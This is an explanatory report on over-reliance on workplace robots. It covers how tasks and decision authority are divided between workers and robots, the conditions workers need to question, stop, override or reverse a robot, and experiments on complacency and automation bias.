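# Over-reliance on Robots at Work: Who Decides, and Whether Workers Can Question, Stop or Reverse a Robot

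## Robots at work and what it means to override one

A workplace robot is a programmable machine that moves itself or other objects with some autonomy. Examples include welding arms in car plants, driverless trucks that carry pallets through warehouses, machines that help nurses lift patients, and the first humanoids on production lines. They all make choices as they work, such as how to get around an obstacle, where to grip a part, or which order to fetch next. Here, "robot decision" means any such choice, whether the machine or software on a remote server makes it, and does not imply that either one thinks.

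Robots make some wrong decisions, and employers commonly expect the people nearby to catch the mistakes. Over-reliance means depending on a robot more than its performance warrants. It can come from a worker's habit of not checking, or from how an employer has set up the work, if nobody on the floor has the means to check the robot or the right to act on what they see.

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put the number of industrial robots in operation worldwide at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones in 2025, 59 percent of them in China. These statistics define an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, in practice usually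 an arm, so they exclude driverless trucks that have no arm.

Employers have good reasons to buy robots, and some of the best concern safety. *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025), from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, gives many examples. In furnace tapping, a worker stirs metal at 2,000 degrees Celsius with a long oxygen lance and may be showered with burning sparks. A robot arm in a heatproof cover can do the stirring instead. Robots also package radioactive waste and take over the repeated lifting that wears out backs and shoulders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a robot in Germany took throat or nose swabs from 52 patients with no health worker in range of infection, and it could do up to 300 tests a day. Anyone who tells workers to distrust all robots has to consider the safety benefits that would be lost.

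### How different robots decide

The simplest robots follow a fixed program. A technician programs an arm with a series of positions, and the arm goes through them in order, thousands of times a day. If a part arrives two centimetres out of place, the arm still goes to the programmed position unless a sensor halts it. Such errors repeat, so they are fairly easy to recognise. Many cobots (collaborative robots, which can share a workspace with people without a fence if the application is suitably designed) also run on fixed programs, so a worker can learn little from the name "cobot" about how a robot decides.

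Mobile robots are driverless vehicles that carry goods. The older type, the automated guided vehicle, follows a set path, such as a wire in the floor, and waits when something blocks it. Newer ones calculate their own route by comparing a stored map with what their sensors detect, and they calculate another if a pallet is in the way. People on the floor may know where a newer robot is going but not which route it will take.

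In a warehouse with dozens of these vehicles, another program, the fleet manager, assigns jobs to robots, typically based on distance, battery charge and the urgency of the order. It also controls which vehicle goes first at a crossing. A worker watching one vehicle sees only the result. Stopping that vehicle may achieve little, because the fleet manager can assign the same mistaken job to the next one. Similar software also assigns tasks to people. The ILO discusses it as algorithmic management, and lists better task allocation among its benefits and excessive surveillance and work intensification among its risks.

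The newest kind of robot runs on a neural network that has learned its movements from examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* combines two such networks. A "vision-language-action" model turns camera images and verbal instructions into motor commands, and an "embodied reasoning" model plans the task and coordinates with people and other robots. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that the planner can handle multi-step tasks lasting several minutes. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it can also verify that a step has succeeded and suggest corrections. The same source reports a score of 91.3 percent on tests of finding the right moment in an action, such as when to stop pouring coffee, which is useful but means the planner got roughly nine moments in a hundred wrong.

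When a learned model controls a robot, no programmer has written out how it grips or moves its arm, so a technician cannot look up the line of code that made it grip the wrong part. People can still stop the robot or give it another instruction, but they may have to retrain the model to remove the cause of the error.

A trial at Mercedes-Benz gives an idea of how well such robots now work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November. The company had put it into Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robots picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in the right containers. One model tracked the workflow while another controlled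 the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, though the trial was still a proof of concept. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the hope that technicians will spend less time on repetitive kitting and more on complex assembly.

At a 96 percent success rate, one operation in 25 fails. A robot that did 1,000 operations in a shift would leave 40 failures for somebody to find, and a technician watching it would have long stretches between them with nothing to correct. Neither Gasgoo nor EconoTimes reports who dealt with the failures at Mercedes-Benz or how, which matters about as much as the success rate for a factory that wants to move beyond a trial.

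### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

How much a worker can notice depends on how closely they work with the robot. The policy brief *Advanced Robotics and Automation* distinguishes three forms of interaction. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) commissioned it in 2022 from researchers in Germany and Belgium.

In coexistence, a person and a robot meet only briefly and share no goal. The brief's example is a transport robot that passes a supervisor in a warehouse. In cooperation, they share a goal and the tasks are divided in advance. For example, a robot arm drives the screws into a gearbox housing, and a worker then fits the wiring. In collaboration, they act on the same object at the same time, as when a nurse and a robot lift a patient together. They divide the subtasks as they work and change the division if the situation calls for it.

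These forms make different errors visible. The supervisor in the warehouse will see that a robot is about to hit a shelf but may not know where its load belongs. The worker at the gearbox knows what the arm was supposed to do and can compare that with what it does. The nurse can best feel that something is wrong but has the least time to respond. The division of the task also shifts during the lift, so it may be unclear at a given moment whether the nurse or the robot is leading. Researchers also use scales of "levels of automation" to grade how much of a decision the machine takes over. These levels are separate from closeness, since a highly autonomous robot may never come near anyone.

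### Four ways to intervene

In everyday speech, "overriding" a robot can mean almost any interference with it. The word covers four different acts, and an example with a single pallet shows how they differ.

Suppose a mobile robot carrying a pallet of solvent slows down in front of bay 12. A worker nearby knows that solvent belongs in bay 21, away from the heaters.

The worker can question the decision, which means challenging it and getting it checked, for example by radioing the control room or looking at the order on a tablet. The robot keeps running in the meantime, so questioning helps only if the answer comes before the robot lowers its forks. Questioning is also the right choice for a worker who is unsure, because the robot may be right if, for example, the site moved its solvent store last night.

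The worker can stop the robot by pressing the button on its side, but this only stops the motion. The pallet is still on the forks, the vehicle is now blocking the aisle, and the order in the fleet manager still gives bay 12 as the destination. If a colleague clears the stop and restarts the vehicle without changing the order, it may continue and put the solvent next to the heaters.

Overriding the decision means replacing the robot's chosen action with one a person chooses. Here the worker changes the destination to bay 21, or switches to manual control and drives the pallet there. This requires more than stopping the robot does. The worker must have access to the order or the manual controls, know the right action as well as recognize the wrong one, and have decision authority, which is the right to make a choice that the other party must follow. A site can sensibly let everyone stop a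 robot but only some people redirect it.

If the pallet is already on the floor, someone has to reverse the action by lifting the pallet out of bay 12 and correcting the stock record, which by now lists solvent there. If the fleet manager has already used that record to send another robot to bay 12, someone has to cancel that job too. Some actions cannot be reversed. A robot can back away from a drum it has crushed, but this does not undo the solvent spill.

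An employer who says that workers "can always override the robot" may mean only that there is an emergency stop button. The button prevents injuries, and no other form of override can replace it when a person is in the robot's path. But a worker who thinks a pallet should go to bay 21 cannot use the button to send it there.

### Too much reliance and too little

Simple arithmetic can clarify the word "warrants" in the definition of over-reliance. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the time and effort the check takes. Suppose the robot misplaces one pallet in 500, a misplaced pallet takes 40 minutes to find, and a ten-second glance at the label would always reveal the error. The expected loss per unchecked pallet is 2,400 seconds divided by 500, or 4.8 seconds, which is less than the time the glance takes, so a worker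 can reasonably skip it.

Now suppose the supplier changes its labels and the robot begins to misread them, sending one pallet in 50 to the wrong place. The expected loss from skipping the check rises to 48 seconds per pallet, nearly five times the ten seconds a check takes. A worker who keeps skipping it is over-relying on the robot, even though the worker's behaviour has not changed. Checking is also worthwhile at the old error rate if a mistake could do more harm, such as putting solvent near heaters.

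The opposite mistake is under-use, which means depending on a robot less than its performance warrants. A nurse who finds the lifting robot slow and lifts patients by hand is under-using it, and risks a back injury that the hospital bought the robot to prevent. The same person can make both mistakes with the same robot, trusting it with loads it handles badly and not using it for loads it handles well, so general advice to trust robots more, or to trust them less, is not much help. EU-OSHA instead asks that workers know the exact capabilities of the system they work with.

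### What the safety agencies warn of

EU-OSHA lists over-reliance, mistrust, complacency and reduced awareness of the situation among the risks of dividing work between people and robots. Complacency, which experimenters have studied for decades, means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. EU-OSHA also links high robot autonomy to a weaker feeling of responsibility for the task, so the people around the most independent robots may be the least attentive. It advises employers to avoid work in which the robot sets the pace or the worker cannot interrupt it.

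The ILO puts more weight on bodily harm. Software glitches, sensor failures and misinterpretations by AI can make a robot move unexpectedly, causing crush injuries, fractures and cuts. The ILO also warns that over-reliance on robots can erode workers' skills and leave them less able to respond to the unexpected. These two risks are worse together, because the worker facing an unexpected movement is then out of practice.

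Job control is how far workers can influence the method, timing and pace of their own work. The ILO says it tends to increase when autonomous systems are introduced, because workers can better allocate their time, but also that robots can significantly reduce it. It cites the same EU-OSHA research for both claims. Both can be true, since a technician who supervises six robots has a very different job from a packer who feeds one. The effect seems to depend on which tasks the employer leaves to people.

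Both agencies summarise other people's research and describe what can go wrong, but they don't estimate how often over-reliance on a robot leads to injury. The problems they list are worth checking for in a given workplace, though the lists are weak evidence that any one of them is common.

### What a successful correction needs

For the worker in the aisle to keep the solvent out of bay 12, five things have to be true at once.

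1. Someone has the role. A role definition states who does each task, who decides, who may stop or restart the robot and who answers for the result. Without one, several people may watch the pallet go by, each supposing that it is somebody else's business.
2. That person notices the error in time. This takes attention, and also information: a worker who cannot see the order has nothing to compare the robot's action with. It gets harder as one person comes to direct many robots, a change that EU-OSHA expects.
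3. A control is within reach, it works, and it performs the act that the situation calls for. A stop button is the wrong control for a pallet that is already on the floor.
4. The person knows how to use it, including what the robot will do afterwards.
5. The person is free to use it. A worker who expects a reprimand for every minute of lost output may see the error, stand next to the button and leave it alone.

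The correction fails if any one of these five conditions fails. If each condition held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so a workplace that did well on each one would still leave about two errors in five uncorrected.

The conditions that let a worker override a robot are unlikely to be independent in practice, and losing one can weaken another. A worker whose manager has twice complained about needless stops has little reason to keep watching for errors, and someone who never uses the manual controls will forget how they work. If nobody has pressed the stop button for a year, the employer cannot tell from that alone whether the robot has been reliable or the workers have given up.

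## How tasks and decisions are divided between workers and robots

A worker can correct a robot's decision only if whoever set up the job gave the worker a part in that decision. Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. It covers who lifts a box, but also who chooses the next box, who checks the stack and who may refuse it. An employer can make this division deliberately, or without noticing, by buying a robot, letting it do all it can and leaving the rest to the staff.

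### From Fitts's list to stages and levels

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Engineers still use the list, often calling it MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). *An Empirical Study on Workers’ Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, by Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues, summarises it as follows: people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising, judging, and drawing general conclusions from particular cases, while machines are better at routine repetition, deduction and doing several things at once. A designer who follows the list assigns each task in a job to whichever is better at it.

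Parts of Fitts's list are now out of date. A robot arm still applies force more steadily than a human hand, but software now does some of the judging and improvising that Fitts reserved for people. Critics also object to what the method leads to. Schmidbauer and colleagues describe it turning into "leftover" allocation, in which a company automates everything it can and leaves the remaining tasks, such as monitoring, to people. Those tasks are hard to do well because people's attention drifts when a machine does nearly all the work.

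Fitts's list also assigns each task as a whole to either the person or the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: sensing (gathering information), analysis (working out what it means), decision (choosing what to do) and action (doing it). A designer can automate each stage to a different level. Because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, designers using the model first consider its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

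The model takes its levels from an older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

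If a worker is too busy to answer, a robot at level 5 waits, while one at level 6 proceeds. At level 7, the worker can no longer question the decision before the robot begins, and may only be able to stop the robot or reverse what it has done.

The mobile robot with its pallet of solvent can serve as an example. Suppose its fleet manager chooses bays without asking anyone.

| Stage | What the robot and fleet manager do | What remains for a person |
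|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Scan the barcode; detect walls, people and pallets | Noticing whatever has no barcode, such as a leak or a smell |
| Analysis | Look up the goods in the stock record; work out whether an aisle is blocked | Knowing that the stock record is wrong |
| Decision | Choose the bay and the route, then inform the dispatcher (level 7) | Changing the order, if the dispatcher reads it in time |
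| Action | Drive to the bay and lower the forks | Stopping the vehicle, or lifting the pallet out again |

A single autonomy score for this robot would not show that the worker who can smell the solvent has no part in the decision stage. The employer could fix that without changing the other three stages. For pallets with a hazard label, the fleet manager could drop to level 5, propose a bay and wait for the dispatcher to approve it. If the site moves 500 pallets in a shift, one in 50 carries the label and each approval takes 30 seconds, the dispatcher would spend five minutes a shift on ten approvals. Approving all 500 pallets would take more than four hours, and the dispatcher would probably begin to approve them without looking.

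The model describes a job better than it predicts how people will perform in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with other critics that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in real plants. An employer can learn from a table like the one above that the dispatcher has the right to change the order, but not how often the dispatcher will catch a mistake.

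### Fixed and changing allocation

The simplest arrangement fixes the division before work starts, as with the robot arm and the worker at the gearbox. Everyone can learn it, and a new colleague can read it off a sheet. But it stays the same when the worker is tired, a feeder jams or a customer orders an unusual batch.

Changing allocation lets the division of tasks shift during the job. The number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of tasks that either the worker or the robot can do. Schmidbauer and colleagues studied an assembly job with 18 tasks, 13 of which could be done by either the worker or the cobot, giving 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to share the work. Before each run, workers chose a division by dragging tasks on a screen into a lane for the human or the robot.

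Software can also decide whether a worker or a robot does a task. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by what they base the decision on. Some systems use a camera to score the strain of the worker's posture, and give the next lift to the robot when the score passes a limit. Others estimate the worker's stress from their heartbeat, or use the complexity of the task and the distance to the parts. One system lets workers reject a proposed task through an augmented-reality display, and each rejection makes the software less likely to propose that task to them again.

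Language models let workers influence the allocation by talking. The review describes a planner to which a worker can say "I have a headache", after which the model raises the penalty for assigning that worker any task that would make it worse. In more recent work, a model processes a narrated video of an assembly job and produces both the task list and the assignments, with no manual programming. Lagomarsino and colleagues warn that such models often answer ambiguous instructions confidently when they should ask what the person meant. A worker may then believe that the robot has accepted one request while it carries out another.

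Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, give enough detail to show who has the last word in such a system. The worker may do any task at any time. The software gives every remaining task a cost, and the robot takes the task with the lowest cost above zero. Each cost is a product of several factors:

- A factor of 0 rules a task out, for example because the worker has already done it or is holding the part.
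- A language model turns the worker's spoken request into a second factor. It is 0.01 if the worker wants the robot to do the task, 100 if the worker wants to do it personally, and 1 if the worker has expressed no wish.
- Distance supplies a factor between 0 and 1, which is higher for parts near the worker's hand, so that the robot tends to fetch the far ones.
- If the camera system judges that the worker has done a task wrongly, that task gets a factor of 0.001.

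Suppose a worker says "I'll do the feet" and then places a foot in a position the camera system classifies as wrong. Correcting the foot scores 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, before distance is taken into account, while a task nobody has mentioned scores 1. The robot favours lower scores, so at equal distances it will move the foot first, even though the worker had claimed that task. This helps if the worker made a mistake, but if the worker put the foot there for a reason the software doesn't account for, the robot overrides a correct decision.

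The worker also cannot quickly object by voice, because a new request takes effect only when the robot chooses its next task. If someone sees the arm reaching for the wrong part and says so, the arm will finish the movement anyway. A site using this kind of allocation would still need a separate stop control and a way to tell the robot that the part is where it should be.

### Three ways roles become unclear

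In some workplaces, a necessary duty is assigned to nobody. For example, a supplier's manual might say that "the operator" should check each stack for stability, while the factory's job sheet for operators dates from before the robot and mentions only loading film and removing waste. Each document looks complete, but nobody on the floor has the job of checking the stacks. This may go unnoticed for months if the stacks are usually stable.

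Sometimes two parties share the same duty. For example, a dispatcher and a forklift driver may both have the right to redirect a pallet. Each may correct the same mistake in a different way, so that the second order cancels the first, or each may leave the correction to the other. In Merlo and colleagues' system, the robot and its human partner share a duty in this sense, since both check whether a part is in the right place. The software prevents one kind of clash by blocking the robot from any task that involves the object in the worker's hand.

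Control of a decision can also pass between worker and robot without notice. Human-factors researchers call it mode confusion when a person believes a machine is in one mode and it is actually in another. A mobile robot standing in an aisle might be waiting for traffic to clear, after which it will move off by itself, or a colleague might have stopped it, and it will stay there until somebody restarts it. If the robot shows the same amber light in both modes, a worker who guesses wrong may step in front of it just as it is about to move.

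Workers may be surprised or confused when a system changes the division of work during a task. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a robot that shares a physical task with a person and measures fatigue from electrical signals in the shoulder muscles. The robot begins as a follower and gradually takes over more of the effort as the person tires. The worker hasn't requested this change, so it may come as a surprise. Merlo and colleagues make a similar point about systems that estimate stress or trust, where workers never meant to send the signals and may not understand why the work has been reassigned.

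A system can announce each change in who does what and wait for the worker to acknowledge it, which is safer but interrupts the work. If the worker starts every change, none comes as a surprise, but the worker has another decision to make. For a small change, such as who fetches the next part, a light or a spoken notice may be enough. The worker should acknowledge a change in who is responsible for stopping the robot, because otherwise the worker and the robot might each be relying on the other to watch.

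Little of the evidence on how workers and robots divide tasks and decisions is quantitative. EU-OSHA says that employers need to clarify responsibility and accountability. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction*, Sen, Kudła and colleagues (2025) warn that uncertainty about authority and responsibility may lead to delays or safety risks. This warning was a premise of their study, and they did not measure any delays. They held twelve interviews, nine about three experimental building projects and three with researchers on work design. In one project, which used a plastering robot, people had to step in frequently because the sensors missed slight variations in the surface. One participant described juggling several software interfaces at once while monitoring the robot. A worker in that position could easily lose track of which program was controlling it.

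### Experiments on who should decide

The best-known experiment on how much say workers want found that they do not want as much as possible. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues recruited 24 people around a university campus. Each person worked with a mobile two-armed robot, which could only fetch, and a human assistant, played by a researcher, to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts.

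Each participant tried three ways of dividing the work, in varying order. In the manual one, the participant assigned all 16 subtasks on paper. In the semi-autonomous one, the participant chose only their own subtasks and the robot divided the rest. In the autonomous one, the robot assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three, so the experiment did not test the effect of letting participants decide it.

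| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Shared | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Person | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

The robot's plans were faster to make and somewhat faster to carry out. Faster planning accounts for 285 of the 347 seconds saved between the top and bottom rows. Participants had no chance to practise planning, and might have become quicker at it.

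Participants also said they would be more willing to work with the robot again if it assigned the tasks. Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. Participants' written comments were more mixed. One person called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to "assign tasks but allow the person to override them". The experiment did not test that arrangement, which is the closest to what many employers say they provide.

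The researchers repeated the experiment with a person in place of the robot, who pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same algorithm made the plan. Answers differed between the three arrangements on only two questionnaire items, both about how well the team had performed. So the wish to hand over authority was much clearer with a robot than with a person, possibly because the robot was slow at fetching and planning gave it something useful to do.

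In a 2022 experiment, 21 pharmaceutical industry workers had a second job to do alongside their work with a cobot, as people in real workplaces usually do. The cobot assembled 12 injection devices, six of which needed testing, while the participant solved puzzles on a laptop by connecting a trail of symbols. In one round, the participant decided which devices to test and whether to test them by hand or leave that to the cobot. In the other, the cobot decided, and always gave the participant three of the six tests. Doing more tests by hand helped the team because the cobot could start on the next device in the meantime.

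The effect of authority depended on how hard the puzzles were. When people with easy puzzles were in charge, they did more tests by hand than the robot would have given them, but solved fewer puzzles. People with hard puzzles did fewer tests by hand when they were in charge, but did no better on the puzzles. Both groups found being in charge more demanding. Preferences split almost evenly, with 11 people for human authority and 10 for the robot's, and people tended to prefer whichever arrangement had felt easier. With only 10 or 11 people in each group, the exact balance could easily differ in another sample. Still, the result makes sense, because people benefit less from the right to decide when they have no attention left to use it.

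Schmidbauer and colleagues doubted that students were representative of factory workers, so they tested their cobot at an Austrian electronics manufacturer with 25 employees, most of them from production. In one round, the workers divided the shareable tasks themselves. In the other, the cobot did every task it could, which left the worker with four. Eighteen of the 25 preferred to divide the work themselves. They felt more in control and more competent, and were more satisfied with how the division came about.

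The same workers rated their collaboration with the robot better under the fixed division, and were no more satisfied with the result when they had chosen the division themselves. They also found the work physically harder when they chose, because they kept more of it. The researchers set no targets for speed or quality, so the workers could enjoy choosing without facing consequences for a poor choice. They tended to give the cobot the handling tasks and keep the comparing, confirming and inspecting for themselves, although the researchers had told them that the cobot could do those too. A leftover allocation, which gives workers only the tasks the robot cannot do, would have taken most of that checking away from them.

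Merlo and colleagues found a similar preference in the laboratory. Fourteen students and staff assembled 14 puzzle pieces with a robot, once with assigned tasks and once with free choice and spoken requests. Twelve preferred the free version, one preferred the assigned version and one had no preference. Frustration was lower in the free version, and mental demand was not significantly higher. In the assigned version, nearly 70 percent of participants either could not work out how the system divided the tasks or had not paid attention to it, which makes it hard to question an assignment.

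The free version was also faster, partly because people did more of the work, handling 8.7 pieces on average instead of seven. An experimenter identified the participants' actions manually in this test because the cameras could not track that many pieces quickly enough. Automatic correction of human errors was used only in a pilot with one expert participant. The study is therefore good evidence that people like this kind of influence, but weak evidence that the whole system would work in a factory.

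These experiments disagree partly because deciding took more effort in some than in others. Gombolay and colleagues' participants had to solve a scheduling puzzle for three team members, which took about five minutes. Schmidbauer and colleagues' workers dragged boxes on a screen, and Merlo and colleagues' participants spoke a sentence. People seem happy to hand over the work of scheduling but less happy to lose their say over what they do themselves. The Austrian workers were also thinking about their own workplace, whereas the campus recruits were there for only 90 minutes.

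It also matters who controls each part of a single movement. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, had 26 people grind simulated damage off a screen with a tool on a robot arm. Someone had to control where the tool went (position) and how hard it pressed (force), and participants tried all four ways of dividing these between themselves and the robot. When the robot controlled both, it made errors the researchers had planned, and the person had to press a button to correct them.

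| Who controlled position | Who controlled force | Median rating of own autonomy (1 to 21) | Average usefulness rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20.5 | 0.18 |
| Person | Robot | 18.5 | 1.04 |
| Robot | Person | 6.5 | −0.01 |
| Robot | Robot | 4.5 | 0.66 |

People lost very little of their sense of autonomy when they gave up control of force, but most of it when they gave up control of position. They were also more frustrated and ground away more undamaged surface when the robot steered and they pressed than when the roles were reversed. Mol and colleagues take this as support for Fitts's list, because the better division uses human dexterity for steering and the machine for steady force. But the robot also set the pace when it steered, so some of the frustration may have come from having to keep up with it.

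Full automation was the fastest, and people rated it the second most useful even though it gave them the least autonomy. Anyone who measures only whether workers accept a robot could therefore miss how little control workers feel they have. Acceptance may also fall over months of supervision, and a short experiment cannot detect such a decline.

None of these experiments measured whether people who had handed over task allocation would notice when the allocator began to make serious mistakes. Gombolay and colleagues' participants were right to rely on a scheduler that produced near-optimal plans, but their preference for ceding control to it does not justify removing workers' ability to overrule a scheduler that plans badly. On the present evidence, a sensible default is to let software propose the schedule and to keep an easy way for workers to change their own part of it.

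### One person, several robots

When one person supervises several robots, they have the same formal authority but less time to use it. The number of robots one person can handle is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich proposed this measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, together with neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

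The formula is

robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

While one robot runs unattended, a person can serve others. If each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the person can serve nine others during that run, for a total of 10 robots. If each needs 3 minutes of attention, the person can serve only three others, for a total of 4. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore expect one person to handle more robots when each can run longer unattended and needs less interaction. A clearer screen that shortens each intervention can thus increase that number as much as a more capable robot can.

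The result is an upper limit and a poor staffing target. At 10 robots, the person in the first example is busy every minute of the shift, with no time to walk to a vehicle, talk to a colleague or consider whether a robot that reports no problem, such as the one carrying solvent to bay 12, is doing the right thing. If the person should also spend a minute checking each robot in every cycle, interaction time rises to 2 minutes and the formula gives 5.5, so the limit falls to five robots.

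The formula also assumes that robots need attention one at a time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it describes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence without false alarms. In practice, a robot can fail while the operator is busy with another. If each of 10 robots needs attention a tenth of the time, at random and independently, two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹). This figure excludes queueing, which makes overlaps more frequent because a robot may still be waiting when the next one stops.

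Faults in a warehouse are often linked. A network failure can stop all 10 vehicles together. If a worker restarts them one at a time and each takes a minute, the last one waits nine minutes. If each takes five minutes, it waits 45. A supplier's new label can make every robot misread the same pallets. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who studied the supervision of several robots, assumed that the robots were far from the operator and did independent tasks. Vehicles that share an aisle do not work independently, since one stopped vehicle can block three working ones.

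People may also be unable to supervise as many robots as the formula allows. Gombolay and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which operators with more than two mobile robots reported a much higher workload and performed worse. In another experiment, operators missed more surveillance targets when they controlled more robots. To find out how many robots one person can supervise, an employer would do better to stage faults in several robots at once and time the recovery than to rely on an average day.

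### A role table for a palletising cell

A role definition puts all this into a form that people can use at work. The following example is invented, and a real definition would have to be based on the site's own risk assessment. A robot arm behind a fence stacks boxes from a conveyor onto pallets, and a camera checks each finished stack. The people involved are a cell operator, a shift lead who looks after several cells, and a robot technician.

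| Action | Who may do it | What the software may do alone | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm | Anyone, without giving a reason | Stop at any time | Shift lead, for finding the cause |
| Clear a jam | Cell operator; technician if the box is caught in the gripper | Retry the grip once, then stop and call the operator | The person who clears it |
| Restart after a stop | The person who cleared the fault, after checking that the fence is empty and the order is right | Nothing | The person who restarts it |
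| Change the program | Technician, after telling the operator and the shift lead | Adjust the grip within limits that the technician has set | Technician |
| Accept a doubtful load | Shift lead, after looking at it | Hold or reject the load, but never accept it | Shift lead |

The rights to stop and restart the robot are deliberately unequal. Anyone may stop it, including a visiting lorry driver, because an unnecessary stop wastes a few minutes. A wrong restart can injure the person inside the fence, so only the person who knows what was wrong may restart it. The last column lists only people because software, though it can carry out a task, cannot explain to an injured colleague or an angry customer why it let a leaning stack through.

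The row on doubtful loads needs to define "doubtful", or the operator's criteria will differ from the camera's. The site might call a stack doubtful if it leans more than three centimetres, if the camera cannot read a label, or if the operator thinks something is wrong. The last criterion matters because the camera checks only what it has been programmed to check. The operator may also reject a load without asking, and needs the shift lead's approval only to let a doubtful one through.

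The table of who does and decides what is most likely to fail when shifts change. If the operator who stopped the arm goes home before the jam is clear, the incoming operator takes over the duty to clear it and the right to restart the arm. Both operators should say this aloud and sign for it. The panel should show who stopped the arm and why, so that nobody mistakes the stop for a pause between boxes.

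Each role also needs a deputy who is in the building. Suppose that at two in the morning the operator sees the arm putting heavy boxes on top of light ones. The operator is allowed to stop the arm and reject the pallets, but not to change the stacking program, and the technician who can change it doesn't arrive until six. Unless the technician has left an approved older program that the operator is allowed to load, the operator can only stop the robot, and the cell will stand idle for four hours.

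## Why workers miss or accept a robot's errors

The operator of a palletising cell may have the right to reject a leaning stack and still let one through. The operator may not have looked at it, or may have seen the lean but trusted the camera over their own judgement. An accident report might attribute both cases to inattention, but a reminder to look would help only in the first.

### Four processes behind a missed error

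Complacency, or checking too rarely, usually follows a long run without errors. Automation bias means following a system's wrong recommendation despite having better information, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. In social loafing, a person puts less effort into a task because a partner shares it. Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. A worker can lose it through mode confusion, for example by misreading a mobile robot's amber light.

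| Process | Example in the palletising cell | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator stops looking at finished stacks because the last thousand were straight | Record how often people look at the information a check requires, and compare this with how often the failure rate would justify a check |
| Automation bias | The operator sees a stack lean but accepts it because the camera passed it | Have the system give wrong advice while the right information is available, and count the people who follow it |
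| Social loafing | The operator inspects each stack less closely because the camera has already inspected it | Give people the same task alone and with a partner, and compare effort and results |
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator doesn't know that the arm has switched to another stacking pattern | Pause a simulation and ask what is happening and what comes next, or time the recovery from a failure |

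*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* lists complacency and loss of situation awareness as separate problems for people who have moved from doing a job to supervising it. An operator who checks every stack a robot arm builds is not complacent, but may still not realize that the arm has changed patterns. A clearer display would help that operator, but would do little for a colleague who already understands the display and always defers to it.

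The possible reasons for missing an error are harder to measure separately than to define. An eye tracker records where people look, but not what they take in. A slow recovery may result from poor awareness, tiredness or a confusing menu. Most experiments therefore give good evidence that people missed an error, but weaker evidence about why.

### Looking at a defect without seeing it

Inspection suits this kind of research because the experimenters know where every defect is. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long it took. They recruited 44 people and analysed the results of 42.

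Some participants worked alone. The others double-checked boards after Panda, an industrial robot arm, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Everyone had watched Panda move a webcam over a tray of boards, but it did not inspect them. The researchers had decided in advance where the marks would go. There were 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks. The robot's marks were all correct in the first three blocks. In the last block it marked 19 defects and missed five, so it marked 94.8 percent over the whole session.

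People who checked after the robot found 3.30 of those five defects on average. People who worked alone found 4.23 of the same five.

The people working with the robot appeared to work as hard as the other group. Both groups uncovered around 90 percent of each image, and both took about 19 seconds per image at the start and 11 by the end. They also reported similar levels of effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom scanned the display of flight modes but failed to notice that the active mode was wrong for the situation. A manager who watched these inspectors, or timed their work on each board, would not have noticed a problem.

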